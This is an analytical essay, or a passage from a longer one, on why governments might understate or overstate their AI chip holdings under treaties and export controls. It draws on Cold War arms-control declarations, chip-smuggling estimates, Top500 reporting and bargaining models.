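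A state's declaration also determined how many inspections it had to accept. In the first 120 days, the number was 20% of its declared units and sites, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections and Verification*, a section of the Senate's report on the treaty. In October 1990, a Soviet ambassador had told other diplomats to expect 1,600 such units and sites, which would have meant 320 inspections. The Soviet Union declared fewer than 1,000, so its quota was about 180.

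The day before the signing, the delegations laid out their data books in Vienna's Hofburg Palace. According to an official American history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, officers collected copies and were alarmed a few days later, when they had compared the Soviet figures with earlier ones. The same history gives Soviet holdings in the zone at three dates. The last column of the table adds the ceilings the Soviet Union had accepted.

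| | July 1988 | August 1990 | November 1990 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 41,580 | 24,898 | 20,694 | 13,150 |
| Artillery | 42,400 | 18,300 | 13,828 | 13,175 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 57,800 | 32,320 | 29,348 | 20,000 |

A week before the signing, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the Soviet Union would have to destroy about 11,750 tanks. By the day of the count, that number had fallen to about 7,500. Its artillery excess over the ceiling had fallen from about 5,100 pieces in August to about 650.

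Most of this was legal. Soviet diplomats said the army had destroyed, exported or converted more than 4,000 tanks since 1989 and sent another 8,000 to divisions in Asia or depots beyond the Urals, where the treaty didn't apply. The Soviet Union also had other reasons to withdraw. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had promised in 1988 to remove 10,000 tanks from the region the treaty would cover, and Eastern European governments wanted Soviet forces out. The Senate's report nevertheless concluded that the Soviets were apparently also trying to reduce how much equipment they would have to destroy.

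The reassigned units caused a much angrier dispute. The Soviet high command had transferred three army divisions to the naval infantry and created new coastal defence forces. Together these held 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. It had also given 1,791 armoured vehicles to the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated land-based nuclear missiles. These changes altered which service owned the weapons, but not necessarily where they were. Soviet diplomats argued that the treaty didn't cover naval units and that the rocket forces' vehicles were for internal security. When Defence Minister Dmitriy Yazov refused to reconsider, the American negotiator James Woolsey told him the United States would accept their position "over my dead body".

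#### How much did the Soviet Union hide?

American officials first told President George H. W. Bush that the Soviet total was 20,000 to 40,000 items too low. Much of that gap turned out to be an American mistake. Richard Kerr, the CIA's deputy director, testified that American estimates had roughly matched Soviet figures in mid-1988, when the forces were mostly static. As the withdrawal sped up in 1990, analysts lost track of which units were giving up equipment.

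The revised estimates disagree. According to the official history, American intelligence had reduced the gap to 2,000 to 3,000 items by January 1991. But later that year, in a statement in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's report, a critical senator put it at 18,000, with firm evidence for about 4,000. The senator wanted to double the amount the Soviet Union had to destroy. MacEachin's account supports the smaller numbers. He said the CIA could confirm that virtually all the equipment that left the zone was out by the signing or reached its destination shortly afterwards. Between 800 and 1,000 items arrived about a month late, and nobody could prove where they had been on 19 November. Observers also saw about 800 undeclared items being destroyed after the signing. MacEachin thought the Soviets had already "written off" these items as destroyed.

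The Soviet Union probably left out 2,000 to 4,000 weapons, equal to 3 to 6% of the 71,645 it declared, and some of those omissions were probably due to late paperwork. The disputed transfers to other services covered about 5,500 weapons. Between August and November 1990 alone, Soviet holdings of tanks, artillery and armoured vehicles in the zone fell by about 11,600. Moving equipment before the count reduced the declaration more than reclassifying it did, and both reduced it more than hiding equipment.

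#### The settlement

The United States refused to ratify the treaty until the Soviet Union gave way on the reassigned units. In May 1991 General Mikhail Moiseyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, brought a compromise to Washington, and all the treaty's members endorsed a settlement in June. The naval and coastal units kept their weapons, but these now counted towards the Soviet ceilings, so the Soviet Union had to remove an equal number from elsewhere. It could take half of those tanks and artillery pieces from east of the Urals, and it could modify 753 of the armoured vehicles into a type that the treaty didn't limit. The rocket forces' vehicles stayed outside the ceilings but had a separate cap.

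The Soviet Union also made a political pledge to destroy or convert 14,500 weapons beyond the Urals by the end of 1995, in a way satellites could confirm. The Soviet concessions thus made up for most of the reclassified weapons, but only some of those moved east. The other members had much less legal ground to object to the move than to the reclassification, since they had all agreed to count only weapons west of the Urals.

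### Poor enough for cheap loans

Arms treaties provide few cases, and most of the governments involved saw each other as possible enemies. Foreign aid provides a larger sample. The International Development Association (IDA), the part of the World Bank that gives grants and cheap loans to the poorest countries, decides eligibility partly by whether a country's national income per person is below a cutoff. That figure comes from the country's own statistics, so a government that wants to keep receiving aid has a reason to report an income just below the cutoff.

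Kerner, Jerven and Beatty (2017), in *Does it pay to be poor?*, tested whether governments do this. They checked whether reported incomes clustered around the cutoff, as the earlier model predicts. Because statisticians often revise income figures years later, the researchers ran the test on both the heavily revised series that the World Bank offers for download and the figures in old printed editions of the *World Bank Atlas*, which were closer to what officials had seen at the time.

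Patterns consistent with under-reporting appeared in the printed figures, but only among countries that depended heavily on aid. The result held across many versions of the statistical model but was somewhat sensitive to leaving out individual countries. No such patterns appeared in the revised data.

A World Bank paper, *Interactions Among Donors' Aid Allocations*, found no evidence of bunching just below the cutoff. It did confirm that countries had an incentive to stay below it, since other governments also cut their aid significantly after a country crossed the line. The lack of bunching may be compatible with the results of Kerner and colleagues, because the paper appears to have used the revised series, in which they found no bunching either.

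The difference between the two data sets matters for compute because a treaty would apply its limits to the first figures a state declares, and Kerner and colleagues found signs of manipulation in the first figures that states reported. A correction five years later would come too late, because most of the chips would be obsolete.

### When a bigger number is worth more

Under a limit, a state can also gain by declaring too much compute, if the treaty calculates the state's future allowance from the quantity it declares at the start, called the baseline.

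The Washington Conference opened on 12 November 1921 with an American proposal to stop building battleships, scrap the unfinished ones and limit battleship tonnage to 500,000 each for the United States and Britain and 300,000 for Japan. The list of ships to scrap included Mutsu, a new Japanese battleship of 33,800 tons with 16-inch guns, which the Americans considered unfinished. Japan insisted that Mutsu was complete. Its navy had commissioned the ship on 24 October, less than three weeks before the conference, and the Americans suspected that it had done so before the work was finished. Japanese schoolchildren had helped to pay for the ship, which made it harder to give up.

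Japan kept Mutsu and scrapped an older battleship instead. To restore the balance, the United States finished two more modern battleships and Britain built two new ones. The final ceilings were 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan, 5% higher than in the original proposal. By getting one doubtful ship counted as complete, Japan kept a much better fleet and raised everyone's limit. Its relative share didn't change, so this wasn't a pure case of inflating a baseline to win a larger share. A modern equivalent would be a government that counts chips still in their crates, or in a data centre without power, because its future allowance depends on the total.

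Small differences in a treaty's wording can reverse the incentive. Suppose a state holds 1 million chips and the parties agree to a 20% cut. If everyone is honest, the two rules below are equivalent.

| Rule | Honest state keeps | False declaration | Dishonest state keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep at most 80% of the declared total | 800,000 | 1.2 million | 960,000 |
| Destroy 20% of the declared total | 800,000 | 800,000 | 840,000 |

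A state gains by understating its holdings if the declaration determines how much it must destroy, and by inflating them if the declaration determines how much it may keep. The European arms treaty set fixed ceilings, so a higher declaration would only have given the Soviet Union more to destroy.

Requiring inspectors to watch the destruction makes inflation less attractive. A state that had 1 million chips but claimed 1.2 million would have to destroy 240,000 to meet its allowance of 960,000. It would be left with 760,000, fewer than if it had told the truth. However, it could then buy 200,000 new chips and still be within its allowance. This would make little sense for a navy, which needs years to build a battleship, but a data centre replaces its chips every few years anyway.

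### Limits on chips and training runs

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty with specific numbers for AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) an extinction risk. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would apply these thresholds:

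| What the threshold measures | Threshold | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of a chip cluster | 16 H100-equivalents | The state must declare and monitor it |
| Size of a training run | 10²² FLOP | The state must report it in advance and get approval |
| Size of a training run | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model | 10²³ FLOP | Ban |

Under the draft, states would have 120 days to submit a register of their clusters, with the location, type and quantity of the chips, and would update it at least every 90 days. The draft limits training runs rather than the total number of chips a state may own, so a state would understate its chips mainly to keep some of them away from monitors, much as the Soviet Union faced fewer inspections by listing fewer military units.

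Scher and colleagues set the threshold at sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fit in two ordinary AI servers. They chose such a low threshold because a cluster that small would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, even at 8-bit precision and 50% of peak speed. But six such clusters together, at the same efficiency, would need only four months, so the draft forbids states from splitting clusters to escape the rule.

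The rule would be difficult to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. To hide 100,000 H100s in clusters of 16, a state would need 6,250 sites, which seems absurd. If it was willing to break the rule outright, it could use 200 undeclared sites with 500 chips each. That is still a large conspiracy, but each site would be small enough that Scher and colleagues doubt outsiders could find it.

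The training thresholds are vulnerable to smaller lies. Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 H100s for 30 days at 40% of their 16-bit peak. That takes about 1.03 × 10²⁴ operations, so the draft would ban it. If the laboratory forecast 38% instead, the total would be 9.7 × 10²³, and the laboratory could apply for approval. An honest forecast of a new training run's efficiency could easily be off by two percentage points. Inspectors at the site could catch the overrun later, but by then the laboratory would have nearly finished the model.

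The ban would affect many developers from the start. In the 2026 conference version, Scher and colleagues estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit. They argued for a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities, and because better algorithms will produce more capable models with the same computation. These arguments are reasonable, but a limit below current practice also gives more laboratories a reason to understate their compute.

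Some of the draft's rules would block the methods that the Soviet Union used. Broken and surplus chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction, so a state couldn't write them off early. It would also have to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving chips. But neither rule would apply until the treaty took effect, and states would have plenty of time to prepare during the negotiations. A government could encourage its companies to move chips to a country outside the treaty and use them remotely, just as the Soviet Union moved tanks across the Urals before the count. Negotiators could prevent this by basing the register on a date before anyone knew the terms, but they would then need reliable records of where the chips had been.

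The draft could also give states a reason to overstate how many chips they have. It would let the treaty's governing council limit annual chip production while allowing states to replace ageing chips. If the council based each state's replacements on the number of chips registered to it, a state could get more new chips by keeping dead or imaginary ones on the register.

### Where chips differ from ships and tanks

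Scher and colleagues cite the ship inventories of 1922 as a precedent for their chip register, but ships were easier to count than chips. Everyone knew how many battleships Japan had, and the treaty could list them by name, though foreigners couldn't establish how much each ship weighed. Anyone can look up the speed of an H100, but it is hard to know how many a country has. A false chip declaration would therefore probably misstate the quantity rather than the specification, and a photograph of one chip would do little to expose it.

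Tanks are a closer match for AI chips. Kerr told the senators that the weapons in the European treaty were mobile and mostly small enough to conceal rather easily, and that a precise count was impossible. But there were only tens of thousands of them, held by armies with known bases. A large AI power has millions of chips, many of them in commercial buildings that also house ordinary computers. American analysts lost track of Soviet equipment during one year of rapid withdrawals, and a chip stock that grows and moves every year would be even harder to follow.

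Civilian use makes hiding chips more expensive, however. A tank earns nothing whether it is hidden or declared, but 100,000 H100s rented at $2 an hour could bring in about $1.75 billion a year. Serving ordinary customers would leave contracts, invoices and network traffic for investigators to find, so a government hiding the chips would have to give up much of that income. It would do so only if it had a secret use for them that was worth more, such as military work or a forbidden training run, which are the uses a treaty partner would worry about most.

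## Understating because of export controls

American export controls already limit what AI compute China can buy, though no treaty yet limits how much a country may hold. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell the most capable accelerators to Chinese buyers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these rules and keeps the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to buy controlled American goods. BIS officials would be among the first to read a Chinese compute declaration, and their likely reaction is part of c, the earlier model's cost of declaring more.

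### What an honest inventory gives away

A national total alone gives export-control officials little to act on. If China declared 1 million H100-equivalents, they might decide that the controls were too loose, but they couldn't tell which chips had got through or who had sold them.

A breakdown by chip type is much more revealing. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, has never been legal to sell to China, so an entry for 20,000 B200s would be an admission that someone had smuggled them. Declaring legal chips can also expose a state, because the sellers keep records. American companies that want to sell H200s to China have to tell BIS who will use them remotely from China and certain other countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. If BIS had licensed 60,000 H200s and China declared 100,000, the other 40,000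 must have arrived some other way.

Even a count of domestic chips can expose a foreign supplier. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes how Huawei used a Chinese proxy company to obtain about 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Export controls barred TSMC from making them for Huawei. The dies could provide about as much compute as 1 million H100s. An accurate inventory of Huawei's chips and dies would have shown far more than Chinese factories could produce. The arrangement came to light in late 2024, and within months Washington issued a stricter rule for chip manufacturers.

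Investigators can use addresses to identify buyers, and then trace the buyers' suppliers. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, combined Chinese government records with trade and company data. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026, even though the sellers had bundled the chips into much larger contracts. An official list of every large data centre and its contents could make such purchases much easier to trace.

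Such a list could also settle arguments that currently help the buyers. Quartz reported that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips at some three dozen sites in the country's western deserts, though this doesn't prove that the chips arrived. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of diversion, but Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, contradicted him. As long as both positions are tenable, American politicians who oppose tighter controls can cite Huang's.

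### The Top500 as a voluntary declaration

Supercomputer operators have published something like this inventory since 1993 through the Top500 list, which ranks the world's 500 fastest known supercomputers twice a year. Operators submit entries voluntarily, and each entry gives the machine's location, maker, processors and speed on Linpack, a test that involves solving a huge system of equations with 64-bit numbers. The list is a poor measure of AI compute, but it is a long record of what operators chose to disclose as sanctions changed.

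China had 28 machines on the TOP500 list of supercomputers in 2006. China first took the top spot in 2010, and its Sunway TaihuLight held it from 2016 to 2018. By November 2019 China had nearly twice as many systems on the list as the United States, though the American systems were larger on average and had more total performance, according to TOP500 (2019).

American restrictions grew over the same period. In 2015 the United States put four Chinese supercomputing bodies on the Entity List, which stopped Intel from supplying chips to upgrade Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest machine. It added the supercomputer maker Sugon and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology in 2019, as the South China Morning Post's *China expands its share of fastest supercomputers* reported. It added four more national supercomputing centres in 2021 and the server maker Inspur in March 2023.

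| Edition of the list | Chinese systems | US systems |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 227 | 118 |
| June 2023 | 134 | 150 |
| November 2024 | 63 | 173 |
| November 2026 | 18 | 163 |

The 2024 figures are from Data Center Dynamics, and the latest are from Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). A machine stays on the TOP500 list until faster ones push it out, so a country that stops submitting new machines gradually disappears from it. China's count could therefore fall by 200 without China switching off any supercomputers.

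Accounts differ on when China stopped submitting its supercomputers for ranking. Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) says 2023, while Lockwood's *ISC'26 recap* (2026) says 2016. China probably stopped submitting its leading machines before its ordinary ones. In 2022 a Chinese scientist involved in the submissions said they had "halted indefinitely" because of worsening relations with the United States, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*.

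Jack Dongarra, the American computer scientist who co-founded the list, visited Beijing in 2023 and came back thinking that China might already have three exascale machines (at least 1 EFLOPS each), more than any other country. Ling reported in *US guru says China's supercomputer power may exceed all countries* that Dongarra speculated that claiming the top spot might have led the United States to restrict technology further. Dongarra also said that Chinese scientists seemed proud of the machines and had published papers from which outsiders could roughly judge their capabilities.

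### Were sanctions the reason for the silence?

James Lin, who helps run the supercomputing centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argued for the sanctions explanation at a conference in Hamburg in June 2026. Lockwood describes a slide in which Lin matched Chinese entries on the Top500 with institutions on the Entity List. The match is suggestive, but it doesn't prove the ranking caused the sanctions. In 2015 the Commerce Department said it believed the machines it was targeting were used for work on nuclear explosives, which would have been a reason to act even if nobody had ranked them.

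Some institutions stay off the list for reasons other than sanctions. The Next Platform (2025) noted that the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois boycotts it too, and that most of the big American cloud companies don't enter their AI machines. Neither has to worry about American sanctions. However, Chinese institutions participated enthusiastically until they stopped, so a general dislike of the benchmark can't explain much of their withdrawal. Sanctions may also have reduced the number of new machines to submit. Hsiao points out in *China's influence wanes in global supercomputing rankings amid US restrictions* that the steep fall after June 2023 came soon after the United States blacklisted Inspur, which had been one of the largest suppliers of listed systems.

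China's return to the TOP500 list in June 2026 is a partial test of this explanation. LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, entered in first place with 2.198 EFLOPS at 64-bit precision, about 20% more than the American runner-up. It uses Chinese-designed processors and no American chips, so Washington has no US chip supplier to restrict. Its host was one of the centres blacklisted in 2021, so it had little left to lose by drawing attention. In November 2026 China Telecom entered another system, with processors from Hygon and accelerators from MetaX, both Chinese companies, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026). Hygon's chips had last entered the list in November 2018, seven months before the United States blacklisted the company.

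This fits the theory that China discloses what export controls can no longer take away, but an earlier machine, TaihuLight's successor OceanLight, fits it less well. OceanLight also used Chinese-designed processors, and its developers were already on the Entity List, yet they never submitted it. If sanctions explain that decision, the worry must have been about something further up the supply chain, such as the factory that made the chips or the foreign equipment inside it.

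Government secrecy may better explain why the leading machines vanished from the list. Dongarra heard in China that LineShine had no government funding, so its designers felt free to submit it. Lockwood was sceptical because nobody at the conference said who else had paid for it, and he heard that the designers had to fight Chinese bureaucrats for permission. Sanctions are still the most likely reason for the disappearance, but they seem to have worked through officials who controlled what scientists could publish. Sanctions explain the missing commercial systems less well.

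The return was also selective. Dongarra (2026), in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, gives the number of cores, memory, power consumption and speed at four levels of precision, but notes that the processor's manufacturer and fabrication process "are not stated". The two missing details are the ones BIS could use to find a supplier.

### How many smuggled chips there might be to hide

An honest Chinese declaration would have to include smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. At the median estimate, a declaration that left out only these chips would understate the country's AI compute by roughly a third.

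Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's inputs, estimated the same quantity in two ways. The first starts with indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, equivalent to some 282,000 H100s. The researchers lowered this number to account for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling.

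The estimate depends most on the detection rate, which is the share of smuggled chips that authorities and journalists found. If they found a tenth, the true number would be ten times what they found. Epoch AI used a median rate of about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its 90% range is 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a note. This method gives a median estimate of 530,000 smuggled H100-equivalents.

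The second method starts with the vendors inside China. The researchers multiplied the probable number of vendors by the number of chips each sold in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own smuggling. For 2024 they assumed 38 to 150 vendors, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. The median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The two medians are reassuringly close, but they aren't fully independent, since some of the same chips and news reports appear in both. Epoch AI also averaged simulated results from the two methods, which makes the combined range narrower than either one alone, so it may be too narrow.

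Two cases account for about 90% of the known diversions. In one, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware through a front company, though the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 or so could be in China, but Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none are.

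Earlier estimates overlap with this one. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated around 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. All these figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain the gap, though countries often record the same trade differently. If it was smuggling, Chinese customs officers seem to have recorded the servers when they arrived. They had no obvious reason not to, because reselling these chips isn't illegal in China. A Chinese company might also report its smuggled chips openly to its own ministry, which would then decide whether to publish the figures.

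### What DeepSeek and Huawei said about their chips

Companies face the same pressures as governments, and statements by two Chinese companies about their chips have started a dispute. But these weren't state declarations, and neither company was reporting China's total compute.

DeepSeek wrote in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips. Nvidia designed it to be legal to sell in China, and sold it there until the United States banned those sales in October 2023. A month after DeepSeek's paper, Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which it couldn't talk about because of export controls. He offered no evidence. The research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips, but thought they were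 a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s, another model made for China.

These figures can all be true, except for Wang's claim that the chips were all H100s. DeepSeek gave the size of the cluster it used for one training run of about two months, while SemiAnalysis was estimating all the chips the company could use. Many readers took DeepSeek's figure for the company's total, and DeepSeek had little reason to correct them.

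The legal question is whether DeepSeek had restricted chips. In June 2025 an unnamed American official said that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s and had tried to get more through shell companies in Southeast Asia. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. That September, in material published with a paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek acknowledged that it also owned A100s and had used them for preparatory work. Its parent company had bought thousands of A100s before the ban, so the admission carried little risk. It is unclear from the public evidence whether DeepSeek also had H100s.

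Within a few months, Huawei went from playing down its chips to publicizing its plans for them. In June 2025 its founder, Ren Zhengfei, told People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, that the United States had exaggerated Huawei's achievements and that its best chip was still a generation behind. Two days later Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September Huawei published a roadmap with names, dates and speeds for its Ascend chips up to 2028.

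Ren's modesty was useful while Washington was considering further restrictions, and the roadmap was useful for winning customers, especially as Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips. The two statements are compatible, because the roadmap had the Ascend 960 reaching about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second in late 2027, roughly what the H100 could do in 2022. Huawei didn't say how many it would make, and production volume is the less flattering figure. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 output to provide less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia's.

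### Rented chips and the November 2026 rule

Until recently Chinese companies had less reason to hide chips they rented abroad, because American rules generally allowed such rentals, subject to checks on who the customers were and what they did with the chips. BIS changed this on 19 November 2026 with a rule intended to stop companies using foreign data centres to get around the limits on shipping chips to China.

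According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or certain other countries. The same applies to anyone who later re-exports the chips or transfers them within a country. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, a small fraction of what a modern AI data centre holds.

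Data centres that already provide more than this to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned users.

Suppose a Malaysian company rents 500 H100s to Chinese customers at each of two sites. Each site is below the threshold, but if the company has linked them to work as a single system, BIS adds them together, and their total processing performance of about 15.8 million is over the threshold. The company could separate the sites, as the rule intends, or falsely claim that it had. It could also accept a customer's claim to be Singaporean without asking who owns the customer.

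If a Chinese declaration included rented compute and named the sites, American suppliers could no longer plausibly claim not to know who was using them, and the data centres' owners might lose access to new chips. The Chinese renters would then lose their compute. Past rentals could also be a problem because, according to Morrison Foerster, in the rule BIS makes contestable assertions about whether earlier arrangements were legal. Host governments have a similar incentive to undercount their Chinese customers, since they need licences for their own data centres. China could avoid the issue by insisting that chips be counted in the country where they are.

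### Why a state might overstate its domestic chips

Export controls can also give a state a reason to inflate its declaration. If China can make enough good chips itself, refusing to sell it Nvidia chips only costs American companies money, and opponents of the controls have made this argument for years. China therefore has a reason to exaggerate its domestic chips while hiding its foreign ones.

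The Chinese supercomputer LineShine supports the message that export controls don't work, without any false figures. People's Daily's *LineShine's repeat TOP500 win highlights China's homegrown tech strength* (2026) celebrated its lead in 64-bit performance. It is much less impressive for AI. Its peak 16-bit performance is about 11 EFLOPS, equal to about 11,000 H100s, and smugglers may have brought dozens of times that much computing power into China. Jimmy Goodrich, a technology policy researcher at the University of California, told Reuters that China was hoping to "convince the world export controls are useless" and hoping people would ignore the details.

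This can backfire, because an official who reads about a Chinese success may conclude that the controls don't yet cover enough, rather than that they have failed. Goodrich also called LineShine evidence of a loophole and wanted stronger controls on ordinary processors, according to The Next Web's *China takes the supercomputer crown without US chips*.

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China will do the opposite and conceal its strengths until they are mature, and that its target of 300 EFLOPS for a national computing network may have been a feint, chosen to look ambitious without alarming Washington. This is speculation, and it fits poorly with the industry ministry's later announcement of a national total of 1,882 EFLOPS.

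The incentives to overstate domestic chips and hide smuggled ones can cancel out in the total. Suppose a state holds 800,000 domestic H100-equivalents and 200,000 smuggled ones. In the earlier model, let v − c be 2 for domestic chips and −2 for smuggled ones, with k = 10 for errors in each category. The state then declares 1 million domestic H100-equivalents and no smuggled ones. The total is correct, so inspectors who checked only that would find nothing wrong. To detect the false declaration, they would have to open the servers and see who made the chips.

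## Understating to avoid alarming rivals

Even with no treaty limit and no export controls, a government might hide chips to avoid alarming a rival. Suppose China declared 3 million H100-equivalents when American planners had expected 2 million. The planners might conclude that China would soon train stronger models than they had thought, and could use them for cyberattacks or weapons design. The United States might respond by building data centres faster and skipping safety tests to save time. If it doubted that it could catch up, it might sabotage Chinese data centres or, in the extreme case, bomb them before China could use its lead. These possible responses add to c, which in the earlier model is the harm to a state from declaring more compute.

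This reasoning fails if the planners already knew about the extra million chips, or if they think chips matter little in war. Fear can also make a rival more cautious, as the Soviet Union hoped when it exaggerated its bomber and missile forces in the 1950s.

### Feigning weakness

In late September 1950, American officials were deciding whether to invade North Korea and unify the country. China wanted to stop them, yet it hid its preparations. In late November, American commanders thought they faced at most about 70,000 Chinese soldiers, but more than 300,000 had entered North Korea by mountain roads, with orders to stand still whenever aircraft appeared. UN forces launched an offensive on 24 November, and a Chinese counterattack defeated it.

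If China had shown its army openly, it might have deterred the Americans without a fight. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) explains why a state might give up that chance. A strong state gets better terms in negotiations if its rival knows it is strong, but if the talks fail, it would rather fight a rival that thinks it is weak and hasn't prepared.

In his model, a state that is either weak or strong makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand. The rival accepts it or goes to war, and before fighting it can pay for extra forces. Suppose the two dispute something worth 100, war costs each side 10, and the extra forces cost the rival another 10. These made-up figures give the state's chance of winning:

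| | Weak state | Strong state |
|---|---|---|
| Against an unprepared rival | 30% | 80% |
| Against a prepared rival | 25% | 50% |

The extra forces are worth 5 to the rival against a weak state and 30 against a strong one, so the rival buys them only if it thinks the chance that the state is strong is above 20%.

If the rival initially thinks both types are equally likely, a weak state demands 50 and gets it. A strong state demands 70 three-quarters of the time, which reveals its strength, and the rival responds to that demand by preparing fully and fighting two times out of three. The other quarter of the time, the strong state demands 50, as a weak one would, giving up 20 to avoid the risk of war. With other numbers, the rival sometimes rejects the low demand too, and the strong state prefers this because it would rather fight an unprepared rival than accept such poor terms.

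If the extra forces cost 15 instead of 10, the strong state feigns weakness two-thirds of the time, because a modest chance that it is weak is enough to deter the rival from buying them. It bluffs less often when surprise is more valuable. If the strong state would win 90% of wars against an unprepared rival, it feigns weakness only a sixth of the time, because a smaller chance that it is strong is now enough to make the rival prepare.

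Feigning weakness also works badly for a state that everyone thinks is strong. In the original example, if the rival starts out 80% sure that the state is strong, a strong state feigns weakness only about 6% of the time. The United States is in this position with compute, because no Chinese planner would believe that it had few chips, but China has more room to pretend.

A low compute declaration is also less convincing than a low demand in bargaining. A state that demands 50 instead of 70 gives up something real, while a state that leaves a million chips out of its declaration gives up only what it would have gained by looking stronger. The low figure therefore warrants some of the suspicion given to cheap talk.

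### What to conceal and what to reveal

China's army would have been much less useful if American aircraft had found it on the road. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call a military capability clandestine if it may stop working once an adversary knows about it. A new tank is not clandestine in this sense, because it still works after the enemy has read about it. In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines, but kept this secret because the Soviets could make the submarines harder to hear. A spy ring eventually told the Soviets, and the Americans needed years to recover some of the ability.

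Green and Long argue that a government deciding whether to reveal a capability should consider whether it is unique and how easily the adversary could counter it. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a programme in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet command systems, including those for nuclear forces. It kept this secret because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. But in 1983 it revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence radio traffic, to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. Revealing this was less risky because other methods could provide similar intelligence and the Soviet air-defence bureaucracy was likely to resist an expensive overhaul. *Conceal or Reveal*, their later study of Cold War submarine hunting, found that the same considerations explained what the United States revealed.

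By this test, a state should usually reveal its compute total. H100s aren't unique and run just as fast after a rival has counted them, and the rival may need years to build matching data centres. The state should hide details that a saboteur could use, such as a weakness in a site's cooling system or the identity of the cluster that trains its military models. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, similarly suggests that a navy could reveal how far away it can hit a ship while keeping the missile's technical data secret.

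In Slantchev's model, expensive countermeasures make feigning weakness more attractive, because a little doubt is enough to prevent them. Green and Long draw the opposite lesson from a rival that struggles to respond, since they think slow countermeasures make disclosure safer. For compute, a state has a reason to hide chips if looking small could prevent its rival's build-up, but it has little to lose by declaring them if the rival is already building as fast as it can.

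### When openness helps an attacker

A rival is unlikely to accept a total that it cannot check, but checking creates its own dangers. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states rarely agree to limit arms because inspectors also learn things that would help in a war. This deters agreement even though inspections can prove compliance and both sides would save a lot of money on weapons. A workable agreement needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would do better to attack with what it has learned.

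Suppose a state would gain 6 by hiding chips successfully and lose 4 if caught. It will comply if the chance of detection is at least 60%. Suppose also that inspections that thorough would show a rival how to disable the state's main data centres, and that the rival would be tempted to attack once inspections had a 50% chance of detecting hidden chips. Then no level of inspection would make the state comply without tempting the rival to attack.

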